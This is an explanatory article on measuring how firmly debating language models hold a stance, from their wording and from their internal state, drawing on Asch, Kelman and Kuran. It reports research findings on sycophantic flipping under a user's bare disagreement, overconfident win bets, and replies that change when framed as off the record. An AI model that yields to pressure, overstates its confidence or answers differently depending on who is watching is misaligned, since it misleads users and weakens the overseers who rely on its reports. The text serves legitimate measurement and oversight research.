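# Measuring stance stability in language-model debates from text, and why stated agreement can differ from internal state

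## What does it mean for a debating model to hold a stable stance?

In a multi-turn debate between language models, two or more models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question and then respond to each other's messages over a number of turns. Each participant is an *agent*, a model together with its instructions and the conversation it has received so far. People who run such debates often want to know how firmly an agent holds its *stance*, the side or answer it states on the question, and they usually judge this from the transcript. An agent looks committed if it repeats its answer in confident words and persuaded if it writes "I concede", but either impression may be wrong. An agent can concede in one message and return to its old answer in the next, and it can also change its answer when nobody has argued with it.

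*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early, simple form of the debate procedure. Each agent first answers alone. The program then copies the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response, and it can repeat this step for any number of rounds. In one example, two agents work out how many gems a chest holds. Agent 2 gives the correct total, 595, in its first answer. Agent 1 answers 225, then 560 after seeing Agent 2's work, and then 595. Agent 1's last message expresses agreement with "the second agent" and is word for word the message that Agent 2 wrote one round earlier. The model may have redone the calculation or copied the message, and the text would look the same either way.

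### Three uses of debate

Du and colleagues used debate to get better answers from language models. With three agents and two rounds, a ChatGPT model of the time solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems, against 67.0% for a single agent, and 85.0% of grade-school word problems, against 77.0%. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, lists several later evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat one well-prompted model or a set of independent samples. Arithmetic and word problems have an answer key, so an evaluator can tell a good change of stance from a bad one. Some firmness still helped. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", possibly because of their training, and prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

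Debate can also help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models more capable than their supervisor. Models argue for competing answers, and a human or a weaker model reads the arguments and decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of debate from the round-robin discussion and majority voting that other researchers use to improve answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate made human judges more accurate, while its effect on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvement to decline.

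To interpret a stable stance in an oversight debate, we need to know who chose it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the experimenters assigned each debater an answer to argue for. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also includes "open debate", in which one debater chooses its own answer. A debater that defends an assigned answer to the end is following instructions, so its consistency tells us almost nothing about which answer it would choose itself.

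The remaining use is to simulate how opinions form and shift in a group. Qian put 50 questions on political and social issues to committees of two or three models. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, gave two agents roles in an institution and had them discuss a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript. They use "debate" in a weak sense, since they don't instruct either agent to win or to agree. Questions of this kind have no answer key. As Qian points out, consistency doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is right, nor does a change of position necessarily mean that it has made an error.

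### Four things that a transcript can blur

In an invented debate about whether public transport should be free, agent A argues for abolishing fares and agent B for keeping them. A opens in turn 1 with "Fares should be abolished." After B brings up the cost, A writes in turn 2, "I still favour abolition, though funding is a real concern." A's whole message in turn 3 is "You make an excellent point about funding." In turn 4 A writes, "I concede. Fares should stay." The experimenter then privately asks A the original question again, and A picks "abolish".

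In turn 3, A agrees with a message from B, which is different from changing sides. Someone can think funding is a serious difficulty and still want free buses, and A wrote roughly the same thing one turn earlier. People use the word *concession* both for granting an opponent's point, as in turn 3, and for giving up one's own stance, as in turn 4, so the term is ambiguous.

The stated answer in turn 4 is the opposite of the one in turn 1. A change of answer between two turns is a *flip*, whatever caused it. Qian's experiment records stated answers and agreement separately at every turn. The agent labels how far it agrees with the message it is answering and picks one of the fixed options on the original question. A separate model then rates how much agreement the reply expresses. Qian treats these as separate outcomes, none of which is enough to establish an underlying belief.

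The private "abolish" is an answer the agent gave when asked again. Re-asking also gives a definition of a stable stance that an experiment can test, which is that the agent gives the same answer both times. How to interpret the result depends on what the experimenter changes between the two askings. They may change nothing, remove the peer, or supply a new argument. Few people would want a debater whose stance stayed the same in every case, even after decisive evidence against it.

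Asking A again once in private also can't establish that B influenced its answer in the debate, because the two answers may differ by chance. Suppose A's answers are independent draws, with "abolish" coming up 60% of the time and "keep" 40%, regardless of what B says. The chance that A answers "keep" in turn 4 and "abolish" in private is then 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter needs a *no-peer control*, which asks the agent to reconsider without showing it a peer's response. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) used this control and found that agents changed their answers in more than a third of cases. It calls these changes "reconsideration instability".

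The model's computation produces all of these, and it need not follow the order of the text. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that many changes of answer are already fixed once the agent has read its peers' messages, before it writes any of the reasoning that appears to lead there. A's new answer in turn 4 may therefore have been fixed before A wrote its reasoning, even though the text reads as if A weighed B's argument and then changed its answer.

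### Asch, Kelman and Kuran

Social psychologists faced the same difficulty with people. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, was suspicious of earlier experiments in which subjects stated an opinion, learned what a majority or some experts supposedly thought, and then moved towards that view. He asked whether the subjects had changed their opinions or whether these shifts were victories "scored only on paper".

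Asch put seven to nine male students in a room and had them say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 trials they unanimously gave a wrong answer. People who judge such lines alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter never did. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a Swiss replication that found a 33% error rate on the lines, and 38% conformity when subjects answered political questions instead.

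Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards. Some who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right, while some had gone along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. Both groups had given the same spoken answers. The interviews were also not fully reliable, because everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done it.

A better way to separate changed beliefs from mere public agreement is to let people answer where the group cannot hear. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, cite an experiment that Asch published in 1956. Conformity fell from 43% in public to 12.5% in private, which is still well above the error rate of people under no pressure. So the majority had changed some subjects' beliefs, but only the public answers of others. Sowden and colleagues tested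 21 people both in public and in private, asking them to judge shades of grey on a scale of about 100 points. Three confederates gave answers about 15 points off. Participants shifted towards the confederates by an average of 1.5 points in private, and answering aloud added another 2.8 points.

The two effects are called *compliance*, going along in public only, and *acceptance*, adopting the view. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes an early demonstration that they respond to different causes. Schoolchildren received a message about comic books that contradicted their views, then wrote essays giving their own opinions. Some were strongly encouraged to side with the message and promised a reward for doing so, while others had a freer choice. The children under pressure conformed more in their essays, but questionnaires from before and after showed that those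 with the freer choice changed their attitudes more.

Kelman soon replaced the two categories with three: compliance, identification and internalization. Behaviour that comes from compliance appears only when the person exerting the influence can observe it. Identification depends on a relationship, and the behaviour appears when the influenced person has that relationship in mind. Internalization fits the new position into someone's own values, so the behaviour appears wherever those values are relevant. An experimenter can test for these differences by removing the observer, or the reminder of the relationship, and asking again. Kelman did this in 1958, using three questionnaires under three sets of conditions, and the results matched the scheme's predictions.

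The economist Timur Kuran applied the idea to politics. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the definitions from his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A public preference is the one a person conveys to others, and a private preference is the one the person would express without social pressure. *Preference falsification* means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody. Citizens who hid their dislike of their governments made those governments look secure, even to other citizens who felt the same way.

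Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, apply this literature to debates between models and ask whether an agent that joins the majority has changed its mind or only its statement. Kuran's definition is probably the easiest part to apply, because it concerns what someone would express under other conditions, and an experimenter can change a model's conditions at will. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do this by collecting two replies from the same history, one that goes to the other agent and an *off-the-record response* that the prompt describes as confidential.

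The rest of the analogy is weaker. The tiny error rate of people judging Asch's lines alone is good evidence that a student had a judgment before the group spoke. A model asked about bus fares may have no such definite judgment. Its private reply is also generated text, and the wording of the private prompt may influence the answer just as a peer does, which is why Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues decline to treat off-the-record responses as access to belief. A reply that changes with the audience meets Kelman's test for compliance, but it doesn't show that the model was seeking approval.

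### What the model computes

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software draws the next token at random from these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the private question to A ends with "My answer is", and the model gives "abolish" a probability of 0.7 and "keep" 0.3. The debate record will show only the chosen word, while the *token probabilities* also show how likely the other word was. If the software draws at random, A will answer "keep" about three times in ten. The 0.7 applies only to this exact input and can change if the experimenter rewords the question, reorders the options or deletes A's earlier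 messages, so it can't simply be read as the strength of A's belief.

The model computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, before it produces the token scores. It passes the text through a stack of layers (32 to 64 in the four models Ni and Zou examined). At every token position, it carries a vector, which is a long list of numbers, from one layer to the next. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into token scores.

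A *readout* is any procedure that turns activations or probabilities into an estimate. A *lens* converts the vector from a middle layer into token scores, which show which words already rank highest at that layer. Ni and Zou used lenses and found that, in some models, an agent that had adopted the majority's wrong answer still represented a fact behind its original answer.

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that the experimenter trains for one task. For the transport debate, the experimenter would collect residual-stream vectors **h** from many passages labeled as either for free transport or for fares, then fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w**·**h** + *b* is positive for one label and negative for the other. Computing the same sum for A's vector in turn 4 estimates which side that vector resembles.

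A probe that classifies new passages correctly shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but not that the model uses it in choosing its words. The probe may also have learned something other than its label suggests. For example, A's input in turn 4 still contains the sentence "Fares should be abolished" from turn 1, and a probe could be responding to that sentence alone. *Internal state* is therefore best understood as what the model computes while answering, so far as some readout can estimate it, without implying a belief.

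### Why evaluators work from text

Reading activations requires the model's weights, which companies that sell access to closed models don't release. Many of these companies also return few or no token probabilities. Du and colleagues said an advantage of their method is that it needs only generated text, so anyone can run it through a public interface. Qian's mixed committees combined one closed model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, and Qian could read answer probabilities only for the open-weight models. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues covered ten models, several of them closed, by comparing only outputs. Ni and Zou needed activations, so they used only open-weight models, none larger than 27 billion parameters.

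Re-asking an agent requires no access to its weights, but someone must run the same model with the same history. Evaluators who have only a finished transcript cannot do this, so they build *text-based proxies*, scores that rely only on what the agent wrote and stand in for something nobody observed. For A, they might count the hedges in turn 2, compare turn 4 with turn 1, or ask an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to score another model's text, how convinced A sounds.

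## How is conviction scored from wording?

*Conviction* is how strongly an agent's text commits to its stance. In the invented debate about bus fares, A opens with "Fares should be abolished" and writes in turn 2, "I still favour abolition, though funding is a real concern." Most readers would find the second message a little less firm. An evaluator can quantify that difference by asking the agent for a number or estimating one from the wording.

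### Confidence numbers

Debaters in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) must end each message with their chosen answer and a confidence level on a given scale. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 100, shows the scores to the other debaters, and tells them to pay special attention to the scores and examine answers with low scores more closely. The score then becomes part of the debate as well as a description of the agent's answer, because a high score may sway the other debaters.

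If the question has an answer key, an evaluator can check whether the numbers are *calibrated*. A calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by bin size. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four signals of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The model's probabilities for the answer options were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated samples, hedging in words, and finally stated numbers.

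Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, got a less consistent result. They told GPT-5 mini to hedge when it was unsure and compared its hedges with the confidence it stated as a number. The numbers had the smaller error on one set of factual questions (0.29 against 0.34), and the hedges had the smaller error on another (0.21 against 0.32). This error can't be calculated for a question like bus fares, because there is no share of correct answers to compare the confidence with.

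### Private bets in sixty debates

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) checks confidence numbers without an answer key. Ten models debated six policy motions in 60 debates, each with an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. The two models in a debate wrote each round's speeches at the same time, so each could read the speeches from earlier rounds but not its opponent's current one. After every speech, the model privately bet from 0 to 100 on its own chance of winning and explained the bet in a note its opponent couldn't see. The prompt suggested thinking of the bet as an amount in dollars, to encourage moderation.

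The average bet was 72.92 after the opening, 77.67 after the rebuttal and 83.26 after the final speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both models finished at 75 or higher.

Only one side can win, so the two true chances of winning must add up to 100. Suppose the first model's true chance is *p* and the models bet *a* and *b*. Their errors add up to

(a − p) + (b − (100 − p)) = a + b − 100

and *p* drops out. Two bets of 80 are therefore 60 points too high in total, whoever wins and whatever a judge would decide. The calculation doesn't show how much of the error belongs to each model.

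A single pair of bets isn't quite conclusive in this experiment, because each model bet before reading its opponent's latest speech, and two sensible forecasters with different information can both believe they are slightly ahead. Different information can't explain the averages, though. Half of all debaters win, so calibrated bets must average 50 in every round.

The models may have thought their opponents were weak, so Prasad and Nguyen had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that the opponent was equally capable. The average bet still rose from 64.08 to 75.20. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the bets rose from 50.00 to 57.08. Making the bets public changed little, as the average bet started at 63.50 and again rose by about 11 points. Telling the models to think about why the opponent could win cut the rise to about three points.

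A bet on winning is different from conviction about the motion, because the experimenters assigned the sides and a model could expect to win with a case it wouldn't have chosen. But the results show that stated confidence tends to rise over a debate anyway, so if A's confidence rises after B's rebuttal, that is poor evidence that the rebuttal was weak.

### Likert ratings and hedge lexicons

A *Likert rating* is a position on a fixed scale of agreement, such as 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree") with the statement "Public transport should be free." The agent can give the rating itself, or a judge can infer it from a message. The half of the scale the rating falls in shows the agent's side. A simple measure of conviction is the rating's scaled distance from the midpoint, |r − 4| / 3, which is 0 for a rating of 4 and 1 for a rating of 1 or 7.

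An agent may choose the midpoint, 4, because it is undecided or because it firmly supports a compromise such as free travel for children, and the formula gives zero conviction in both cases. The steps may also be unequal, so a move from 5 to 6 may not mean as much as a move from 6 to 7. Some numbered scales in debate research measure something other than stance. The judge in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* rates agents from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions of reasoning quality, but an agent can reason well about a question on which it has no firm view.

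A *hedge lexicon* is a list of words and phrases that weaken a claim, such as "perhaps" or "I think". The simplest method is to count them. A count would probably find no hedges in turn 2, because "though funding is a real concern" weakens A's case without using a standard one. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of confidence and found at least one term from an established hedge list in 67.5% of the English answers. Some of the others presumably expressed high confidence and needed no hedge, but a count can't distinguish those from answers whose hedges aren't on the list.

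A more informative lexicon gives each phrase a value, such as 0.7 for "probably". Researchers have often taken these values from a survey in which more than 120 people put numbers on 18 phrases. Tao and colleagues considered 18 phrases too few, so they had four language models write answers at different levels of confidence and paid workers to rate 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, five times each. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its mean squared error was 51, which corresponds to a typical error of about 7 points. Large models prompted to do the same job had mean squared errors of 183 to 385, or typical errors of about 14 to 20 points.

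This comparison favours the small model somewhat, because it learned from ratings collected in the same survey. Tao and colleagues also kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings, dropping those far from the average for the answer's intended confidence level. Some of the dropped ratings must have reflected real disagreement about what a hedge means.

Terranova and colleagues preserved the disagreement among readers in their scores. They recruited ten people per language and asked each for a lower and an upper limit on how confident the AI seemed in its answer. For English, the limits averaged 0.39 and 0.61. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to the limits for each expression. Ratings also differed systematically by language, with Japanese readers giving lower values to expressions of high certainty. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented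 Linguistic Calibration*, build a lexicon of such curves with language models as the readers. One model inserts each hedge into a set of statements, and several others rate how confident the results sound. With a curve for each phrase, an evaluator can see when the values for two turns overlap so much that the difference between them may be meaningless.

### Judges that rate assertiveness

An LLM judge reads the whole message, so it can detect that A's remark about funding weakens the case for abolition. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure with two prompts. The first has the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extract every assertion from a response. If a response calls Obama an American politician who was "possibly" born in 1961, the judge should extract one assertion about his profession and another about his birth. The second prompt has the judge rate how decisively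 the response expresses each assertion, from 0.0 for hesitant or non-committal language to 1.0 for language that leaves no room for doubt. The response's overall decisiveness is the average of these ratings.

The second prompt fixes the scale with rated examples. "The answer is 100" is rated 1.0, a claim that someone was "probably" born in a certain town is rated 0.689, and one with odds of "about even" is rated 0.506. Some of these ratings would cause problems in a debate. "There is not enough information" is rated 1.0, and the prompt prescribes the same for any refusal to answer, so an agent that won't take a side would look fully convinced. A text that begins "Are you open to changing your view?" is rated 0.011, so an agent that politely asks its opponent to reconsider would appear to have almost no conviction. Liu and colleagues leave refusals out of their main results, and a debate evaluator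 should do the same.

Liu and colleagues validated the judge's ratings against human ones in two ways. First, they rewrote 300 short answers so that each contained a hedge, and compared the judge's ratings with the average value that people give to that hedge. The correlation was 0.665, and the rank correlation was 0.643. An older prompt scored only 0.210 and 0.063 on the same test, so a judge's ratings depend heavily on its instructions. The second test used 800 texts of various lengths that people had already rated for assertiveness, and gave correlations of 0.680 and 0.663. At a correlation of 0.68, the judge's ratings account for a little under half of the variation in the human ones (0.68² ≈ 0.46). These figures are probably slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues chose the judge and prompt that did best on these same tests.

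Newer judges match human ratings more closely. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.884 between Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and human ratings on short texts. This is good evidence that the judge rates tone much as people do. But the human raters saw only the wording, so even perfect agreement with them wouldn't show that the writer was convinced.

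### Scoring the bus-fare debate

The table shows invented scores for A's four turns, on the scale set by the MetaFaith examples. The third column averages over all of A's assertions in a message, and the fourth uses only those about fares.

| Turn | A's message | Decisiveness, whole message | Decisiveness, fares only | Side | Agreement with B's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Fares should be abolished." | 1.0 | 1.0 | abolish | nothing to answer yet |
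| 2 | "I still favour abolition, though funding is a real concern." | 0.85 | 0.8 | abolish | partial |
| 3 | "You make an excellent point about funding." | 0.9 | no score | none stated | high |
| 4 | "I concede. Fares should stay." | 1.0 | 1.0 | keep | full |

The whole-message scores hardly change, even though A changes sides, because the judge rates how firmly A writes, and A gives up its position as firmly as it first stated it. To track A's conviction about fares, an evaluator has to score only the assertions about fares and add a plus or minus sign to show which side A takes. If support for abolition is positive, the scores are +1.0, +0.8, a blank and −1.0.

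The conviction score for turn 3 should stay blank because A praises B's argument but says nothing about fares. A score of 0.9 would count the praise as commitment to a position on fares, while a score of 0 would count the silence as doubt. A Likert judge that picked the midpoint would also be counting silence as doubt.

Courtesy and conviction can vary independently. A could have written, "You make an excellent point about funding, and fares should still be abolished," which is just as polite and leaves no doubt about A's stance. A could also have written, "Your funding argument is weak, but perhaps fares should stay after all," which is less polite and shows almost no remaining commitment to abolition. An evaluator who treated agreement as a sign of weak conviction would wrongly rank the first message as less committed than the second. Comparing A's scores with A's own earlier scores is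 also safer than comparing them with B's, since average assertiveness differs greatly between models.

### Wording against repeated answers

A judge's rating shows how sure A sounds. To estimate how sure the model is, Liu and colleagues run it on the same input K = 20 more times. The judge checks whether each new response is consistent with an assertion *a* from the original one. A consistent response counts as 0, an inconsistent one as 1 and an unclear one as 0.5. If x_k is the value for response *k*, the model's confidence in the assertion is

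conf(a) = 1 − (1/K) Σ_k x_k

The *faithfulness gap* is the distance between this number and the decisiveness of the wording:

gap(a) = |dec(a) − conf(a)|

A response's faithfulness score is one minus its average gap, so 1 is a perfect match. Suppose again that A answers "abolish" 60% of the time, whatever B says. Twenty new runs of turn 1 would produce about 12 answers for abolition, a confidence of 0.6. Twenty new runs of turn 4 would produce about 8 for keeping fares, a confidence of 0.4. A's wording is fully decisive both times, so the gaps are 0.4 and 0.6. In the transcript, A looks like a firm supporter of free transport who changed sides, but the repeated runs would show a weak leaning towards abolition that never changed.

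To compare models, researchers average the faithfulness scores within ten equal bands of confidence, then average across the bands. The result is called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). Liu and colleagues calculated it for 16 models on ten datasets. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and their wording often stayed close to fully decisive even when their repeated answers disagreed. With the best simple instruction for each dataset, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. More elaborate prompts, which described the model as highly aware of its own confidence and gave examples of hedges, raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 on one set of questions.

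When a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence, its faithfulness score depends on how much it hedges. If it always sounds certain, its faithfulness at confidence *v* is 1 − |1 − v| = v, which averages 0.5 as *v* runs from 0 to 1. If it hedges every claim to exactly 0.5, its faithfulness is 1 − |0.5 − v|, which averages 0.75. A model can therefore get a higher score just by hedging everything moderately, even though its wording is no more informative. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), which puts the best current models at 0.5 to 0.7, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) both treat 0.5 as the score for wording that is unrelated to confidence. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but too low for one that hedges moderately.

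A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues computed one for each model from its averages on each dataset. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23.

All this assumes that models use hedges the way people do. A model might use "perhaps" in its own way, but an evaluator who learned that usage could still interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this idea on 13 models in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence, again estimated from repeated samples, across the sentences containing it. For GPT-5, these averages differed from the confidence in new sentences by 0.11 on the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets.

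The order of the hedges from weakest to strongest looked more stable, but much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether a model hedges at all therefore seems more informative than which hedge it picks.

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are even harder to interpret. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, the trained version's text was much less decisive (0.46 versus 0.80), but its confidence, estimated from activations and token probabilities, was slightly higher (0.89 versus 0.84). It had learned to write more hesitation and self-correction, so an evaluator who read these as doubt would have been wrong by this measure.

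How closely wording appears to match confidence also depends on how confidence is measured. Across whole reasoning traces, Gani and colleagues found that decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated sampling. Two evaluators using different estimates could therefore disagree about whether the wording of the same text matched the model's confidence.

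### Log-probabilities and judged reasoning

Running a model 20 more times for every turn takes a lot of compute, while token probabilities need only a single run. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities. A log-probability of 0 means that the model gave the token a probability of 1, and lower values mean that the token was less predictable.

In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) recorded log-probabilities while two copies of GPT-4o mini debated what score a student essay deserved. One agent, the Constructor, argued for a range of scores, and the other, the Auditor, looked for weaknesses in that argument. A GPT-5 mini judge then rated each agent's reasoning from 1 to 3 on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence. The judge also flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or serious self-contradiction.

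Responses with higher token confidence tended to get better ratings, but the correlation was not strong, averaging 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. Keramati and colleagues measured how well log-probabilities detected critical failures using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen response with a failure shows lower confidence than a randomly chosen response without one. The AUROC was 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They tried many summaries of the log-probabilities, such as the mean or the slope over different parts of a response, and reported the strongest. They also used only one task, one debating model and one judge, so the figures would probably be lower elsewhere.

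The difference between the roles is a problem for using log-probabilities to measure conviction. Both agents were the same model, yet through the middle of their responses the Constructor's token probabilities were about 0.05 higher than the other agent's. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a supporting argument follows a more predictable path, while a critic has more possible objections to choose from. If so, an agent's log-probabilities depend partly on its role, and they also depend on how conventional its phrasing is. A stock compliment such as "You make an excellent point about funding" could easily have a higher average log-probability than a careful defence of free buses, whichever side the model would pick if asked.

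## How is coherence across turns scored?

*Coherence* is how well an agent's statements in one debate fit together from turn to turn. A conviction score describes one message, but measuring coherence requires comparing messages. In the bus-fare debate, A backs abolition twice, takes no side in turn 3 and concedes in turn 4. Depending on the measure, A flips once or twice, and the debate gets a perfect coherence score on one measure.

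### Counting flips

The most direct method is to label the agent's side in every turn and count the changes. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* to study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with its user. In their debates, a model had to defend an assigned side for five turns while a scripted user disagreed in the same words each time, without giving a reason. A GPT-4o judge compared each reply with the assigned side and labelled it "aligned", "neutral" or "against".

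Let y_t be 1 if the reply in turn *t* is aligned and 0 if it isn't. Over T turns,

number of flips = Σ_{t=2..T} [y_t ≠ y_{t−1}]

where the bracket equals 1 when the two values differ and 0 otherwise. The *turn of flip* is the number of turns the agent stays aligned before its first reply that isn't. Hong and colleagues' formula could also mean the position of that first unaligned reply, but one of their models averaged 0.83, which is impossible if the count starts at 1. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explicitly counts the aligned turns before the flip. On that reading, an agent that holds its side throughout scores 5.

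Qwen2.5-7B had an average turn of flip of 0.83 and flipped 2.63 times per debate out of a possible four, so it was going back and forth, which the turn of flip alone wouldn't show. The 72-billion-parameter version had an average turn of flip of 4.90 and averaged 0.02 flips per debate.

A's labels are aligned, aligned, neutral and against, so *y* is 1, 1, 0, 0. The turn of flip is therefore 2 and the flip count is 1. The turn of flip would be 3 if the evaluator waited for A to take the opposing side, and the flip count would be 2 if the evaluator counted every change of label. Flip counts from different studies can't be compared unless the studies treat neutral replies in the same way.

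The judge can also mislabel a turn. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how models distort positions when they restate them, suggests from a reading of examples that models may mistake a cautiously worded supporting argument for an opposing one. A's turn 2, "I still favour abolition, though funding is a real concern," is this kind of argument. If the judge labels it "against", the turn of flip drops to 1, even though A's stance hasn't changed.

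An experimenter can avoid the judge by making the agent choose from fixed options in every turn. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* does this with Hong and colleagues' questions, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also count explicit choices of stance separately from any analysis of wording. But requiring a choice changes the debate. Agent A would have had to pick a side in turn 3, and both agents would then have read that choice before continuing.

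### The Chameleon study

Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, counted stance changes in longer conversations with models that could search the web. GPT-4o wrote 15 questions on each of 1,180 contentious topics, in areas such as nutrition and vaccines. About a third of the questions challenged a position, for example by asking for counterevidence or criticising methods. For each question, the tested model wrote a search query, received the top 20 pages along with the earlier conversation, and answered. GPT-4o labelled each answer "supportive", "critical", "balanced" or "unclear".

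Ratnakar and Raghavendra combine three quantities into a Chameleon score:

C = √((S² + K² + R²) / 3)

S is the share of the 14 steps between answers where the label changes. R is the source re-use rate, the average share of an answer's sources that had appeared earlier. K is the average confidence at the label changes. It is based on words such as "clearly" or "likely" in the judge's explanation, so it may reflect the judge's confidence in its label more than the model's confidence in its answer.

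| Model | Stance changes per conversation | Source re-use | Confidence | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.512 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.4 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.392 |

These figures are for temperature 0, the least random setting. They hardly changed at higher temperatures, so random sampling probably explains little of the instability.

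The scores are harder to trust than the counts. For GPT-4o mini, S is 9.152/14, or 0.65. The formula would then give 0.60 even if K were zero, and it gives 0.77 with the reported confidence. The reported score is lower, and averaging over conversations can't explain the difference, because with this formula the average of the scores is never below the score of the averages. The formula can also give a stable agent a high score. An agent that never changed its stance but cited the same sources every time would have S = 0 and R = 1. Setting K to 0, since there are no changes to average over, gives a score of 0.58, and the study classes anything above 0.5 as "high chameleon behavior".

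Even the counts depend on which premise the labels refer to. The judge's instructions define "supportive" as agreeing with "the premise" and "critical" as disputing it. Suppose a model consistently holds that coffee is good for the heart. It would support the premise of a question about coffee's benefits and dispute the premise of "Doesn't coffee increase heart problems?" If the judge takes the premise from each question, it will record a change of stance even though the model's view stayed the same.

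Human checks should catch such errors, but the study reports no formal inter-rater statistics. Its main text describes a review of 500 labels in which the reviewers agreed with the judge 100% of the time. Its appendix describes the same review as a spot check with "high qualitative agreement" and leaves the statistics to future work.

In the bus-fare debate, the labels would be supportive, supportive, unclear and critical, which gives S = 2/3. But the formula's list of stances doesn't include "unclear", and leaving out turn 3 for that reason gives one change in two steps, so S = 1/2. The full score can't be computed for A because A cites no sources.

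### Similarity between successive messages

An evaluator can also skip the labels and measure how alike the messages are. An *embedding* is a vector that represents a text, and embedding models learn to give related texts vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. A coherence score can be the average cosine similarity between each message's vector and the next message's vector.

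Embeddings mostly capture the topic, which opponents in a debate share. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, used MPNet, a strong embedding model, to compare "Global warming is real" with other sentences. The similarity was 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, describe the same problem with the two opinions in their title. "Abolish fares" and "do not abolish fares" would very likely also get a high similarity score.

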